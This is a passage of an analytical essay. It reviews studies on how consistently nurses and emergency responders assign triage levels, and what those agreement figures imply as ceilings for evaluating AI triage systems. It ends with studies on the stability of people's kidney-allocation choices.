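A smaller Canadian study, *Reliability of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale* (Fernandes, McLeod and colleagues, 2013), had a similar result. At two Ontario hospitals, 78 nurses rated ten written cases, and 33 of them rated the cases again 90 days later. Agreement (κ) was 0.70 between the nurses and the most common answer to each case, and 0.74 between the nurses and their own earlier answers. With quadratic weights, the figures were 0.79 and 0.83. A system that always gave the most common answer would score an unweighted κ of 0.70 against these nurses, so that figure is a kind of ceiling.

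A 2008 revision of the guidelines had changed the correct level for five of the ten cases. κ was 0.50 for those five and 0.73 for the others. All the nurses had completed standard training in the guidelines, but some may have kept applying the old rules, a mistake they could repeat at every retest. The study could not establish whether the new rules were harder to apply or the nurses had learned them badly.

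Earlier research found lower agreement between raters. *Inconsistency of Emergency Department Triage* (Wuerz, Fernandes and Alarcon, 1998) reported a κ of 0.35 between 87 nurses and emergency medical technicians who rated five scripted patients using the triage systems then in use. In *How reliable is emergency department triage?* (1999), 12 nurses rated five patients twice over six weeks. Their self-agreement coefficient was 0.757, although only four of the 12 gave all five patients the same ratings both times.

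### Where the variation comes from

A Norwegian study allows a fuller calculation because it reports how much of the variation in ratings came from the patients and how much from the nurses. Henning, Lydersen and Døllner (2016), in *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system*, tested the children's version of a Scandinavian scale, RETTS-p. It combines vital signs with a set of symptom algorithms and takes whichever gives the more urgent level. Nineteen nurses rated 20 written cases, and the 12 who still worked in the department rated them again nine months later. The researchers coded the four levels in use from 1 (red) to 4 (green) and divided the variance of the ratings into three parts:

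- 0.627 from differences between the cases
- 0.002 from differences between nurses in how urgent their ratings were on average
- 0.139 left over, called the residual

The ICC is the first part divided by the total:

ICC = 0.627 / (0.627 + 0.002 + 0.139) = 0.816

The ceiling on a model's correlation with one nurse's ratings is the square root of this, √0.816 = 0.90.

The tiny variance between nurses means that hardly any of them were stricter or more lenient overall, but they could still have differed consistently on particular kinds of patients. A nurse might always rate feverish infants as more urgent than her colleagues do, and injured limbs as less urgent. Her average would look normal, and these consistent differences would be counted in the residual, together with slips and passing moods.

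How much a model could gain by learning each nurse's habits depends on how much of the residual is stable habit and how much is momentary noise. If the whole 0.139 is noise, a personal model has almost the same ceiling as a general one, because it can learn only the nurse's average strictness in addition. If half of the residual is stable habit, the ceiling for a personal model is √((0.627 + 0.002 + 0.0695) / 0.768) = 0.95. If all of it is stable habit, the ceiling is 1.

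The second round of ratings could have settled this, but Henning and colleagues instead used it to test whether the average rating had moved over nine months. They found a difference of 0.04 of a level, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that nurses agreed closely with their own earlier ratings. A stable average does not show this, because a nurse who moved five patients up a level and five down would have changed half of her answers without changing her average.

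Their published counts also give a ceiling for exact matches. In each of the 20 cases, the level the nurses chose most often was the one the research group had agreed on beforehand. Those levels account for 513 of the 603 ratings from both rounds, so the ceiling against these ratings is 85%. Two ratings picked at random from the same case agree only about 77% of the time.

The disagreement was concentrated in a few cases. At least 87% of the ratings matched the most common choice in 13 of the 20 cases, but only 60–63% did in four others. One of those four children received 19 green ratings, six yellow and six orange. A test built entirely from cases like these four would have a ceiling near 62% for agreement with the nurses' ratings, even with the same nurses and the same scale.

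In the second part of the study, pairs of nurses rated 200 real children, and 180 of these pairs of ratings were complete. One nurse carried out the triage as usual while a research nurse watched in silence, and each then chose a level independently. They agreed exactly on 133 children, or 74%. The reported ICC is 0.762, which gives a ceiling of 0.87. (The published variance components, 0.519 for patients, almost nothing for nurses and 0.168 for the residual, give a slightly lower ICC of 0.755, but the ceiling still rounds to 0.87.)

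Nearly half of the fall from the written ICC occurred because the real children differed less from one another in urgency than the written cases did, rather than because of worse judgement. If only the variance between patients had fallen and the residual had stayed at 0.139, the ICC would still have dropped from 0.816 to 0.79.

### The choice of weights

*Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* (Gyedu, Agbedinu and colleagues, 2016) tested 59 senior medical students and 43 junior doctors who had no specific training in triage. The participants applied the South African Triage Scale, which combines a vital-signs score with a list of warning signs, to 25 written cases. The researchers calculated κ in three ways from the same ratings.

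| | Students | Junior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted κ | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Linear weights | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.60 | 0.59 |

On the verbal scale the researchers used, agreement was "fair" without weighting and "moderate" with either kind of weighting, because the trainees often chose different levels, but usually close ones.

Weighting changes κ less when raters agree more often. The counts for the 180 Norwegian children give an unweighted κ of 0.61, a linear κ of 0.68 and a quadratic κ of 0.75. In *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi (2015) had ten nurses in Saudi Arabia rate 160 written cases drawn from real visits. κ between the senior and junior nurses was 0.63 unweighted and 0.77 with quadratic weights.

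Only the quadratically weighted κ can be used as R in the ceiling formula. For the Ghanaian students, this gives a ceiling of √0.60 = 0.77. Using their unweighted κ would incorrectly give 0.53.

Quadratic weights have a clinical drawback, however, because they treat a one-level gap as minor wherever it falls on the triage scale. In *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020) prefer unweighted κ because moving a critically ill patient by one level can endanger their life.

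In a Swedish study, *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026) asked 34 ambulance nurses to rate 30 written cases on a local version of the South African Triage Scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 when calculated across the four levels with partial credit for near misses. It fell to 0.47 when the researchers merged the levels into two groups, urgent (red and orange) and non-urgent (yellow and green). The two-group calculation counted an orange rating against a yellow one as a complete disagreement and ignored differences within each group.

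### Trained and untrained raters

A week after the first test in Ghana, ten students and ten junior doctors, chosen at random, each rated ten of the cases again. The students gave the same level 77% of the time and the doctors 74%. In both groups, 98% of the second ratings were within one level of the first.

These percentages are much higher than those for agreement between different people. Given how often the students used each level, their unweighted κ of 0.28 corresponds to about 46% exact agreement between two students. Their 77% self-agreement, corrected for chance in the same way, corresponds to a κ of about 0.69, close to the 0.70 of the trained Brazilian nurses, who had also passed a course and rated clearer cases.

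As with two-option questions, an agreement rate gives only a range for the ceiling on exact matches. With several triage levels, the ceiling lies between A and √A, where A is the average probability that two ratings of the same case agree.

A is 46% for a model that gives every student the same answer, so the ceiling is between 46% and 68%. For a model fitted to each student, A is 77% and the ceiling is between 77% and 88%. A perfect personal model would therefore beat a perfect general one by at least nine percentage points, provided the retest reflects real consistency and not memory.

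Much of the disagreement in Ghana thus seems to have been between trainees who each sorted patients fairly consistently but in different ways. They were also often wrong, identifying on average only 54–55% of the patients whom an expert panel had placed at each level. The junior doctors, who had spent two more years in hospital than the students, did no better.

The Brazilian results are consistent with the idea that training replaces raters' private rules with a shared one, leaving only their own inconsistency. But the two studies used different scales, cases and intervals, so comparing them can't establish this. Training may also make individuals more consistent. Gyedu and colleagues describe nurses at a hospital in Pakistan who had an hour of training in the same South African scale and had used it for at least a month. These nurses repeated 87% of their ratings exactly (confidence interval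 67% to 100%) and matched the same expert panel more often than the Ghanaian trainees did.

Training does not guarantee agreement between colleagues either. The Swedish ambulance nurses had all been trained, yet they used all four levels on nine of the 30 cases and agreed unanimously on only three. The scale lets nurses raise a patient's level on their own judgement, and 74% did so on one case. Removing these manual changes raised alpha only from 0.60 to 0.62, so most of the disagreement had other causes. Part of it may have come from the score itself, which includes whether the patient can walk unaided. Nurses reading identical notes judged this differently.

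By contrast, *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* reports an alpha of 0.78 for 69 Swiss triage nurses who also rated 30 written cases. The Swedish researchers wrote their cases to cover a broad range of presentations, including vague symptoms with nearly normal vital signs, and told participants there were no predetermined correct answers. The cases and instructions may therefore explain as much of the gap between 0.60 and 0.78 as the nurses or the scales do.

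### Written cases and live patients

In a Dutch study, *Repeatability of the Manchester Triage System for children*, van Veen, Teunen-van der Walle and colleagues found that nurses using the MTS agreed more on written cases than on real children. When 43 nurses from two hospitals rated 20 written cases, the quadratic κ was 0.83. When a research nurse watched colleagues at the same hospitals triage 198 children and rated each child independently, κ was 0.65.

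The nurses' exact agreement rates of 81% on written cases and 66% in live triage can't be compared directly. The 81% is the share of nurses who chose the most popular level on a typical written case, while the 66% is how often two nurses agreed. Since √0.66 is 0.81, a live agreement rate of 66% is compatible with up to 81% of nurses choosing the most popular level, so the lower figure doesn't show that agreement fell.

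The fall in κ is a change in the same statistic, so the comparison is fair, but the written cases over-represented urgent patients, which widens the differences between cases and raises κ. The over-representation also affects agreement because nurses often agree best about the sickest patients. Farrohknia and colleagues reviewed a study in which 423 Swedish nurses rated 18 written cases on the Canadian scale. Agreement was 85% for level 1 but only 35% for level 3 and 32% for level 4.

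In live triage, nurses also disagreed about the observations behind a rating. The Dutch nurses who watched the same interview chose the same discriminator for only 28% of the children. Where they recorded a pain score, they gave the same one in 24% of cases. Nurses can disagree in a similar way about written cases when the MTS has no exact rule. In one such case, a two-month-old boy had briefly stopped breathing, and the nurses chose 14 different discriminators.

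Other live studies have produced similar figures. *Inter-rater agreement of the triagesystem RETTS-HEV* (Nissen, Kirkegaard and colleagues, 2013) compared pairs of nurses on 146 patients in Denmark and found a κ of 0.60. In *Comparison of Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Four-Level and Three-District Triage* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), 12 nurses in China triaged 254 patients in person. Weighted κ was 0.69 on the Chinese national scale and 0.73 on the Australasian one.

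A much higher percentage agreement can come from an easier mix of patients. In *Reliability and validity of Chengdu pediatric emergency triage criteria* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), nurses and experts agreed on 97.6% of 252 children seen at a hospital in Chengdu, with a κ of 0.82. But the experts placed 237 of them in the lowest of four levels, so a system that put every child there would match the experts 94% of the time, with a κ of 0.

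The same researchers had two nurses rate 20,540 past visits from the records. The nurses agreed on 92% of them. But of the 605 children one nurse placed in level 1, the other placed only 81 there. If a system were scored against labels like these, its overall score would depend almost entirely on the patients who could safely wait.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, do not settle whether written cases make nurses look more reliable. Ebrahimi and colleagues combined 13 studies of children's triage and found reliability of 0.74 for written cases and 0.71 for live patients, a difference well within the margin of error. An earlier meta-analysis of the MTS, summarised by Souza and colleagues, found higher reliability for live patients (0.86) than for written cases (0.76). *Triage Tool Inter-rater Reliability* (Worster, Sardo and colleagues, 2007) compared the two methods directly,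 and Ebrahimi and colleagues quote its results as about 0.9 for live patients and 0.76 for written cases. Live patients provide visual clues that written cases lack, which may help nurses agree, but a narrow mix of patients lowers κ.

The overall estimate from the 13 studies was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.79. An evaluator should not simply take its square root, because the pooled studies used both weighted and unweighted κ and their results varied far more than chance would explain. Estimates by scale ranged from 0.25 for the Australasian scale to 0.81 for the ESI, with the Canadian scale at 0.57. The MTS figure of 0.755 appears to be the average of the Dutch study's 0.83 on paper and 0.65 with live children, so it describes neither setting.

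Separate ceilings for separate settings are more useful. The table uses only ICCs and quadratic κ.

| Study | Raters and cases | Reliability | Ceiling on correlation with one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henning and colleagues | Trained nurses, written | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Henning and colleagues | Trained nurses, live children | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| van Veen and colleagues | Trained nurses, written | 0.83 | 0.91 |
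| van Veen and colleagues | Trained nurses, live children | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Alquraini and colleagues | Trained nurses, written | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Gyedu and colleagues | Untrained students, written | 0.60 | 0.77 |

These ceilings are uncertain too. The confidence interval for the Dutch live κ runs from 0.56 to 0.72, so the ceiling it implies could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85. A system that correlated with those nurses at 0.78 might have reached the ceiling or might still have room to improve.

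The live figures probably also overstate agreement between two nurses working separately. In both the Norwegian and the Dutch study, the second nurse watched the first one's assessment, so both heard the same answers to the same questions. Separate interviews would have added differences in what each nurse asked and noticed. Van Veen and colleagues considered separate interviews but ruled them out because they could have delayed care. The shared interview reasonably matches the situation of an AI system that reads the first nurse's notes, except that the second nurse could also see the child.

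### Limits of the retests

Some raters may remember their earlier answers when they re-rate only five patients over six weeks or ten cases after one week, which would make the ceiling for a personal model too high. Remembering is less likely after nine months, the gap used in Norway, but nurses may learn something in that time and change their minds for good reason. Souza and colleagues do not state how long their nurses waited between ratings.

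Dropout may also inflate the figures. In both Brazil and Ontario, only 42% of the nurses returned for the second round, and people who volunteer twice for an unpaid test may be more careful than those who drop out. The Brazilian nurses' agreement with the key was slightly higher at retest (0.72 compared with 0.69), which could reflect either practice or the loss of less careful participants. The random selection in Ghana reduces this problem, but ten people per group is a small sample.

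Some figures labelled as self-agreement don't measure it. Alquraini and colleagues report "intra-rater" agreement of 0.87 for both senior and junior nurses. But ten nurses rating 160 cases once each accounts for all 1,600 of their ratings, so there are no second ratings to compare. The figure may describe agreement among nurses of the same rank. An evaluator who used it as a retest figure would greatly overstate how consistent individual nurses are. Ebrahimi and colleagues found no test-retest results to pool in the 13 studies they reviewed.

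All the retests described here used written or scripted cases, because a live patient cannot return in the same condition for a second assessment. Re-triaging real visits from their charts is a partial substitute. Howlett and Atkinson (2012), in *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage*, had a trained nurse do this for about 5,900 visits to a Canadian emergency department. Her ratings were consistent with the original triage in about 85% of visits, and κ was 0.60. But she was usually checking other people's decisions, so the result combines differences between nurses with each nurse's own inconsistency. Asking the original nurses to re-rate their own charts would separate the two, although they would be judging the notes rather than the patient.

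Two rounds of ratings also can't show whether a nurse is wavering or has permanently changed her mind. If she chose level 2 in March and level 3 in June, a third rating in September would help to tell, and several more would help further. Researchers could also show her both answers and ask which she stands by. Neither the Brazilian nor the Ontario researchers did this, so a misread pulse and a considered change of opinion count the same in their self-agreement figures.

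## Reliability and accuracy in mass-casualty triage

Ambulance crews rarely sort large numbers of casualties outside training, so most research on disaster triage uses drills and simulations. Researchers usually compare responders' tags with an answer key and report accuracy, the share of casualties whose tags match the key. They seldom report how often responders agree with each other or with themselves.

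A triage tag can differ from the answer key for three reasons: the responder may have misapplied the protocol, the key may come from a different protocol, or the key may record what later happened to the casualty, which the protocol did not predict. An accuracy figure, like an alignment score, counts all three the same way.

### One casualty under START and SALT

*A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022) describes START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) as a Californian protocol from the 1980s that responders can apply in under a minute. A simulated casualty shows how START differs from SALT. The record *itm_army_eval10k_casualty_2016*, from a simulator made by the US software company Kitware, describes a 22-year-old with an abdominal injury. Fifteen minutes after the injury, the casualty is alert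 but can't walk, takes 12 breaths a minute and has a heart rate of 80. The casualty has serious bruising but no visible bleeding.

*Mass Casualty Triage* sets out START's rules, which never require the responder to judge how bad an injury is. Anyone who can walk is tagged green. Anyone who doesn't breathe, even after the responder opens the airway, is tagged black. A casualty who breathes is tagged red if the breathing rate is above 30, if colour returns slowly to a pressed fingertip, or if the casualty can't follow simple commands. This casualty can't walk but meets none of the criteria for black or red, so the tag is yellow.

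A responder using SALT first asks everyone who can walk to go to a particular place, then asks the rest to wave. The responder then attends to people individually, starting with those who stay still or are obviously bleeding heavily, followed by those who wave and finally those who walked. Before tagging anyone, the responder gives quick lifesaving treatment where needed, such as stopping major bleeding, opening the airway or releasing trapped air from the chest with a needle.

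The responder then checks whether the casualty is breathing, obeys commands or moves purposefully, has a pulse at the wrist, breathes without distress and has no uncontrolled major bleeding. A casualty who isn't breathing is classed as "dead". If the casualty fails any other check, the responder judges whether they are likely to survive with the resources available, and chooses "immediate" if so and "expectant" if not. If the casualty passes every check, the responder judges whether the injuries are minor, and chooses "minimal" if so and "delayed" if not.

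The 22-year-old passes every check, so the SALT tag depends on whether the injury is minor. Kitware's program treats it as minor and assigns green. But the injury has a severity of 3, which Kitware's *In The Moment* defines as "serious", and a human responder who saw the bruising might well choose yellow. An hour after the injury, without treatment, the casualty's systolic blood pressure has fallen from 110 to 78 and the heart rate has risen to 120. The START tag is now red, but the program's SALT tag is still green.

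### Misapplied protocols

START leaves little room for opinion once the responder knows the vital signs. In *Syn-STARTS*, Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) generated written cases to test language models. They kept 2,000 in which a program could confirm the tag from the recorded breathing, circulation and response to commands. Anyone who chooses a different tag for one of these cases has misread it or doesn't know the rule.

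People applying START often choose the wrong tag. *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) pooled 24 studies, mostly of simulated casualties, and found that 73% of tags were correct. Accuracy was 66% for yellow casualties, 80% for red, 85% for black and 87% for green. Individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%, so the average is a poor guide to how responders would score in any particular exercise. Of the 32 studies in the full review, 22 did not specify their reference standard and most of the others relied on expert opinion, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference answers.

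Training experiments give better evidence that people misapply the rules. In an Italian randomised trial that Wisnesky and colleagues describe, 400 non-professional first responders sorted 30 written cases. Those who had just received START training tagged 94% correctly, compared with 60% for the others. *Mass Casualty Triage* describes a test in which the average score of 109 ambulance workers rose from 55% to 75% after a two-hour lesson. The original study, *A two-hour intervention using start improves prehospital triage of mass casuality incidents* (2001), found that the improvement lasted at least a month. Mistakes that disappear after two hours of teaching probably came from not knowing the protocol rather than from firm opinions about who should have priority.

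SALT is harder to score because two of its steps require judgement. In *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance*, Kman, Way and colleagues (2025) placed 282 responders (210 paramedics and emergency medical technicians, and 72 medical students and junior doctors) in a virtual subway station after a bombing. After a short lesson on SALT, each responder tagged and treated the same eleven casualties. Average accuracy was 75.8%, and the ambulance staff did better than the medical trainees. Responders correctly identified the dead casualty 96% of the time, but correctly tagged those in the delayed category only 50% of the time.

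Three emergency physicians wrote the answer key, first separately and then together until they agreed. The researchers later adjusted the scoring after feedback from ambulance staff who took part. A responder who misses a "delayed" tag may therefore have broken a rule, or may disagree with the three physicians about what counts as a minor injury.

Because so many responders tagged the same eleven casualties, the study could have reported the most common tag for each casualty and the share of responders who chose it. Those shares would have given a noise ceiling directly, which the published accuracy figures can't do because accuracy only loosely limits agreement. If two responders each match the answer key on 73% of casualties, their mistakes cover at most 54%, so they must agree on at least 46%. They could agree on all of them if they make the same mistakes. Franc and colleagues planned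 to assess START's reliability as well as its accuracy, but too few studies reported reliability fully.

The few direct comparisons of raters found low agreement. In *Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims*, three trained raters applied SALT to the records of 247 injured children, as if each child were one of 10, 100 or 1,000 victims. κ was as low as 0.37, and the researchers consistently rated agreement as "poor" to "fair". The raters all worked from the same records, so differences in taking a pulse or counting breaths can't explain the disagreement. The study points to SALT's two subjective questions, whether the injury is minor and whether the victim is likely to survive with the available resources. HMP Global Learning Network's *Triage is Broken*, an article critical of START, also reports "extraordinary inconsistency" in tagging during a tabletop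 exercise across six regions of Pennsylvania.

### Protocols that assign different tags

Even responders who apply their protocol perfectly will have some tags marked wrong if the answer key is based on a different protocol. In *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage*, Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied two protocols to the records of 3,097 adult trauma patients at a hospital in Milwaukee. META is a Spanish protocol for ambulance services that send physicians to the scene. Unlike SALT, it has a rule that places patients with certain injuries and unstable circulation in the immediate category because they may need early surgery.

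SALT put 65.8% of the patients in the delayed category and META put 55.4% there, so the two protocols must have assigned different categories to at least 10% of the patients. The true figure could be much higher, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Part of the gap may also be because the hospital's records lacked some of the clinical judgements that the protocols require, so the researchers had to use substitutes.

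The researchers then compared both protocols with two reference standards. One was the Sort score, which adds up points for consciousness, breathing rate and blood pressure. The other was the US expert panel's consensus criteria for mass-casualty triage, which rely on clinical findings and diagnoses. The table gives sensitivity, the share of patients in each reference category whom the protocol placed in the same category.

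| Reference category and protocol | Sort score as the standard | Consensus criteria as the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, META | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Immediate, SALT | 94.9% | 68.6% |
| Delayed, META | 28.9% | 61.4% |
| Delayed, SALT | 1.3% | 72.2% |

SALT identifies more of the immediate patients than META does under one standard and fewer under the other. Its result for delayed patients changes from almost total failure to moderate success. The patients and their SALT tags are the same in both comparisons, but the standards define "delayed" differently. The Sort score limits the category to patients exactly one point below the maximum score, who made up 7.5% of the sample, while the consensus criteria put 83.8% of patients in it. Changing the standard could reverse the ranking of two AI systems in the same way.

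Simulated casualties make the comparison cleaner because a program can apply every protocol without mistakes. *Evaluation of Triage Tagging Protocols Using a Synthetic Dataset* (Clipp, Webb and colleagues, 2025) created 10,000 casualties with injuries typical of recent wars and simulated about 85% of them. The simulator could not handle the rest, mainly because of their body weight. The program tagged each casualty 15 minutes after injury under START, SALT and BCD Sieve (which relies more heavily on vital signs), then ran the simulation for another 45 minutes.

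SALT produced more green tags than the other protocols because it depends on whether injuries are minor, which vital signs may not show. BCD Sieve produced more yellow ones. For example, the 22-year-old with the abdominal injury is green under SALT but yellow under START and BCD Sieve. In *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making*, Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues use the three sets of tags as separate answer keys for a language model, so a model that tags this casualty yellow is wrong only by the SALT key.

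Clipp and colleagues also found that more casualties survived under SALT. In the simulation, each casualty received only the treatments included in the protocol being tested, so this result does not show that SALT sorts people better. SALT includes bleeding control and needle decompression of the chest, BCD Sieve omits needle decompression, and the researchers' strict version of START omits bleeding control. Nobody received further care after triage, so the survival figures mainly reflect those first treatments. To compare the sorting alone, the researchers would have to give every casualty the same care at triage and then provide further treatment in the order set by the tags.

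### Tags that fail to predict outcomes

A responder can apply the right protocol correctly and still assign a tag that doesn't match the patient's outcome. The best-known test of this comes from April 2002, when a commuter train and a freight train collided in Orange County, California, and paramedics sorted the passengers with START. *Does START Triage Work?* (Kahn, Schultz and Miller, 2009) traced 148 of the patients through hospital records. It defined a red outcome as an immediately life-threatening condition within six hours of arrival, a yellow outcome as a hospital stay of at least 24 hours without such a condition, and a green outcome as anything less serious. The following table is based on the published counts.

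| Tag at the scene | Red outcome | Yellow outcome | Green outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

Only 66 tags (44.6%) matched the outcome. Paramedics over-triaged 79 patients and under-triaged three. Chance agreement is 40%, so κ is 0.08. A system that tagged every patient green would have matched 120 outcomes (81%), but it would have made the two most seriously injured patients wait, who had received red tags at the scene and later died.

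The tags were much better at ranking patients than at matching outcome categories. In 81% of pairs of patients with different outcomes, counting ties as half, the patient with the worse outcome had the more urgent tag. Patients with red tags also reached hospital about an hour before the others. If the purpose of triage is to decide who goes to hospital first, the 44.6% match rate understates how useful the tags were.

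Kahn and colleagues could not tell how much of the mismatch came from START's rules and how much from paramedics misapplying them. They found clear evidence of misapplication for seven patients, who were recorded as walking at the scene but tagged yellow or red. All seven had green outcomes, so correct tags would have raised the number of matches to 73, or 49%.

START's walking rule doesn't cover patients who might be able to walk but whom a colleague has already strapped to a backboard. Paramedics seem to have treated patients on backboards as unable to walk, including 22 who turned out to have green outcomes. But if they had tagged every patient on a backboard green, they would have under-triaged ten people with more serious outcomes.

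START over-triaged 53% of patients at the train crash and under-triaged 2%, but it can also mostly under-triage. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* (Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study of 125 patients in which START under-triaged 57% and over-triaged 7%. The two studies had different patients and reference standards, so neither shows that START is too cautious or too lax in general.

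Triage protocols can agree with each other and still predict poorly. Wisnesky and colleagues include a study that applied three triage systems to data on 208 victims of the 2005 London bombings. The systems performed identically, and their highest priority category included only half of the critically injured. A language model that reproduced those tags perfectly would also have left the other half out of that category.

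Treatment complicates outcome keys further. In Kitware's *itm_army_eval1k_casualty_548*, a simulated 29-year-old with a bleeding leg can still walk after 15 minutes, so START, SALT and BCD Sieve all give a green tag. With a tourniquet, the casualty is still green an hour later. Without one, blood pressure collapses and all three tags become red. An outcome key would count the first green tag as correct with the tourniquet and as under-triage without it, although the casualty's condition when tagged was the same.

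### Responders who tag the same casualties twice

No mass-casualty study appears to have published how often responders give the same casualty the same tag twice under the same protocol. Some studies have tested responders twice but reported only group averages. In *Paramedic accuracy using SALT triage after a brief initial training*, 159 paramedics took a 13-question test after a lesson and another test later. They averaged 10.9 correct answers on the first test and 11.0 on the second. Even if both tests used the same questions, the average number of answers each paramedic changed could be anywhere from 0.1 to 4.1, which puts self-agreement between 68% and 99%.

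An Iranian study comes closer to a retest but changed the protocol between rounds. Mehralian, Pazokian and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of SALT Triage method*, had two emergency nurses tag 100 simulated casualties with SALT, and again a month or two later with a modified version that included lists of minor and fatal injuries. One nurse's accuracy rose from 62% to 92%, and the other's from 55% to 92%. Any change in a nurse's tags could come from the new lists, practice or the nurse's own inconsistency, so the study can't provide a self-agreement figure.

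The study does show how much SALT's undefined terms matter. In the first round, one nurse tagged 23 of the 53 yellow casualties green and the other tagged 25 green. In the second round, both tagged all 53 correctly. The gain is partly circular, because the researchers based both the lists and the answer key on the same consensus criteria. But the lists also increased agreement between the nurses. The published counts imply that they agreed on at least 90 of the 100 casualties in the second round. Both nurses kept under-triaging red casualties, each tagging eight of the 13 yellow in both rounds.

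The closest usable figure for self-agreement comes from everyday triage. The Ghanaian trainees tested by Gyedu and colleagues gave the same rating about three quarters of the time when retested after a week. They did not face sirens, time pressure or a crowd of other casualties. Without similar data from disaster exercises, an evaluator can't estimate how well an AI system could predict an individual responder's tags.

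### The expectant category

START has no equivalent of SALT's "expectant" category, and the difference matters for a casualty such as the one in Kitware's *itm_army_example_casualty_14*. This 44-year-old has a fatal head injury and is unresponsive, but has a normal heart rate, a pulse at the wrist and a breathing rate of 11. The casualty can't follow commands and is therefore red under START, and is also red under BCD Sieve. The program's SALT tag is black, with the explanation that the casualty is not likely to survive. (Under the SALT guideline itself the tag would be grey, because the casualty is still alive.)

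The SALT decision is partly factual. Responders have to estimate the casualty's chance of survival, how much treatment would help and who else needs the same crew, and they can get any of these wrong. But even with perfect estimates, they would have to decide how small a chance justifies letting someone wait, and how to weigh that person's chance against other people's.

Suppose a crew can spend the next half hour either on one casualty, who has a 20% chance of surviving with treatment and none without it, or on two others, whose chances of survival would each rise from 70% to 85%. Treating the first casualty saves 0.20 lives on average, while treating the other two saves 0.30. A responder who wants to save as many lives as possible will tag the first casualty expectant, but one who gives priority to the worst-off may choose immediate. They can agree on every number and still choose different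 tags, so rechecking the casualty's vital signs would not resolve their disagreement.

If only one other person needs the crew, treating that person saves 0.15 lives on average. A responder who wants to save the most lives should now treat the first casualty, whose vital signs and injuries haven't changed. A rule based only on the casualty's vital signs can't account for who else needs the crew. START's designers made the decision in advance so that responders don't have to make it at the scene. Under START, a casualty who is breathing but can't follow commands is always red, however poor the prognosis and however few the ambulances.

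Fixed lists of fatal injuries make the tag more consistent, but they too replace the responder's judgement with one made in advance. Mehralian and colleagues' list includes full-thickness burns over 80% of the body and brain injury with gasping, near-death breathing. Anyone with one of these injuries is expectant whether there are two ambulances or twenty. The 44-year-old, who is breathing steadily, doesn't fit the brain injury description and would probably be tagged red. Kitware's SALT tags also depend on whether the injuries are survivable, and Clipp and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation ignored the available resources. Even a perfect match with these tags therefore doesn't show that a system can decide when scarcity should make a casualty expectant.

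In the virtual bombing, many of the 282 responders disagreed with the answer key about the one expectant casualty. Kman and colleagues count these answers as inaccurate, and say that responders are most likely to make a critical error by wrongly tagging someone dead or expectant. Some of those who disagreed may have misjudged the injuries, which better training could correct. Others may have thought that the casualty's small chance of survival justified a crew's time. Training could teach them to match the key, but that would not show that their original choice was a mistake.

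## Experiments that put the same moral choice to the same people again

The responders in the virtual bombing tagged the expectant casualty only once, so nobody knows how many of those whose tag differed from the answer key would have chosen the same tag a week later. Researchers have run that kind of retest with a different choice, in which participants decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants see the same facts each time and have no protocol to apply, so a changed answer can't come from a new observation of the patient or a misremembered rule.

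### Two patients and one kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned members of an online panel in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, each describing two fictional patients. In the second and larger of their two studies, the descriptions gave each patient's weight, number of elderly dependents and years on the waiting list, as well as the years of life they would gain and the hours a week they could work afterwards.

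Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second, so a participant could face the same pair 20 times. The researchers varied the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left to make the repeats harder to recognise. They calculated response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match that person's most common answer. With two options, this share can't fall below 50%.

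The results cover the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least half of the questions. In the second study, people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on the three easy pairs, such as one in which one patient would gain 20 years of life and the other five. On contested pairs, where fewer than 75% of all answers favoured the same patient, people departed from their usual answer 10% of the time in the first study and 12–14% in the second. The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 10–18%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

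In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with eight features, including past crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Average departures ranged from 6% to 20% across pairs of patients, and were lowest where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

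These percentages understate how often two answers from the same person conflict. Someone who chooses Patient A 80% of the time gives the other answer 20% of the time, but two of her answers chosen at random differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An evaluator who asks each person once and then again later would see the higher figure.

### How much of the disagreement lies between people

Responses to S2C1, a contested pair of patients in the second study, can separate disagreement between people from each person's own inconsistency. Patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents and has waited five years, but could work only 10 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours and is overweight. People chose patient A in 63.2% of all answers. Mean response stability was 85.8%, with a standard deviation of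 14.1 percentage points.

Suppose first that everyone had the same 63.2% chance of choosing Patient A each time. Two answers from one person would then match about 54% of the time:

0.632² + 0.368² = 0.535

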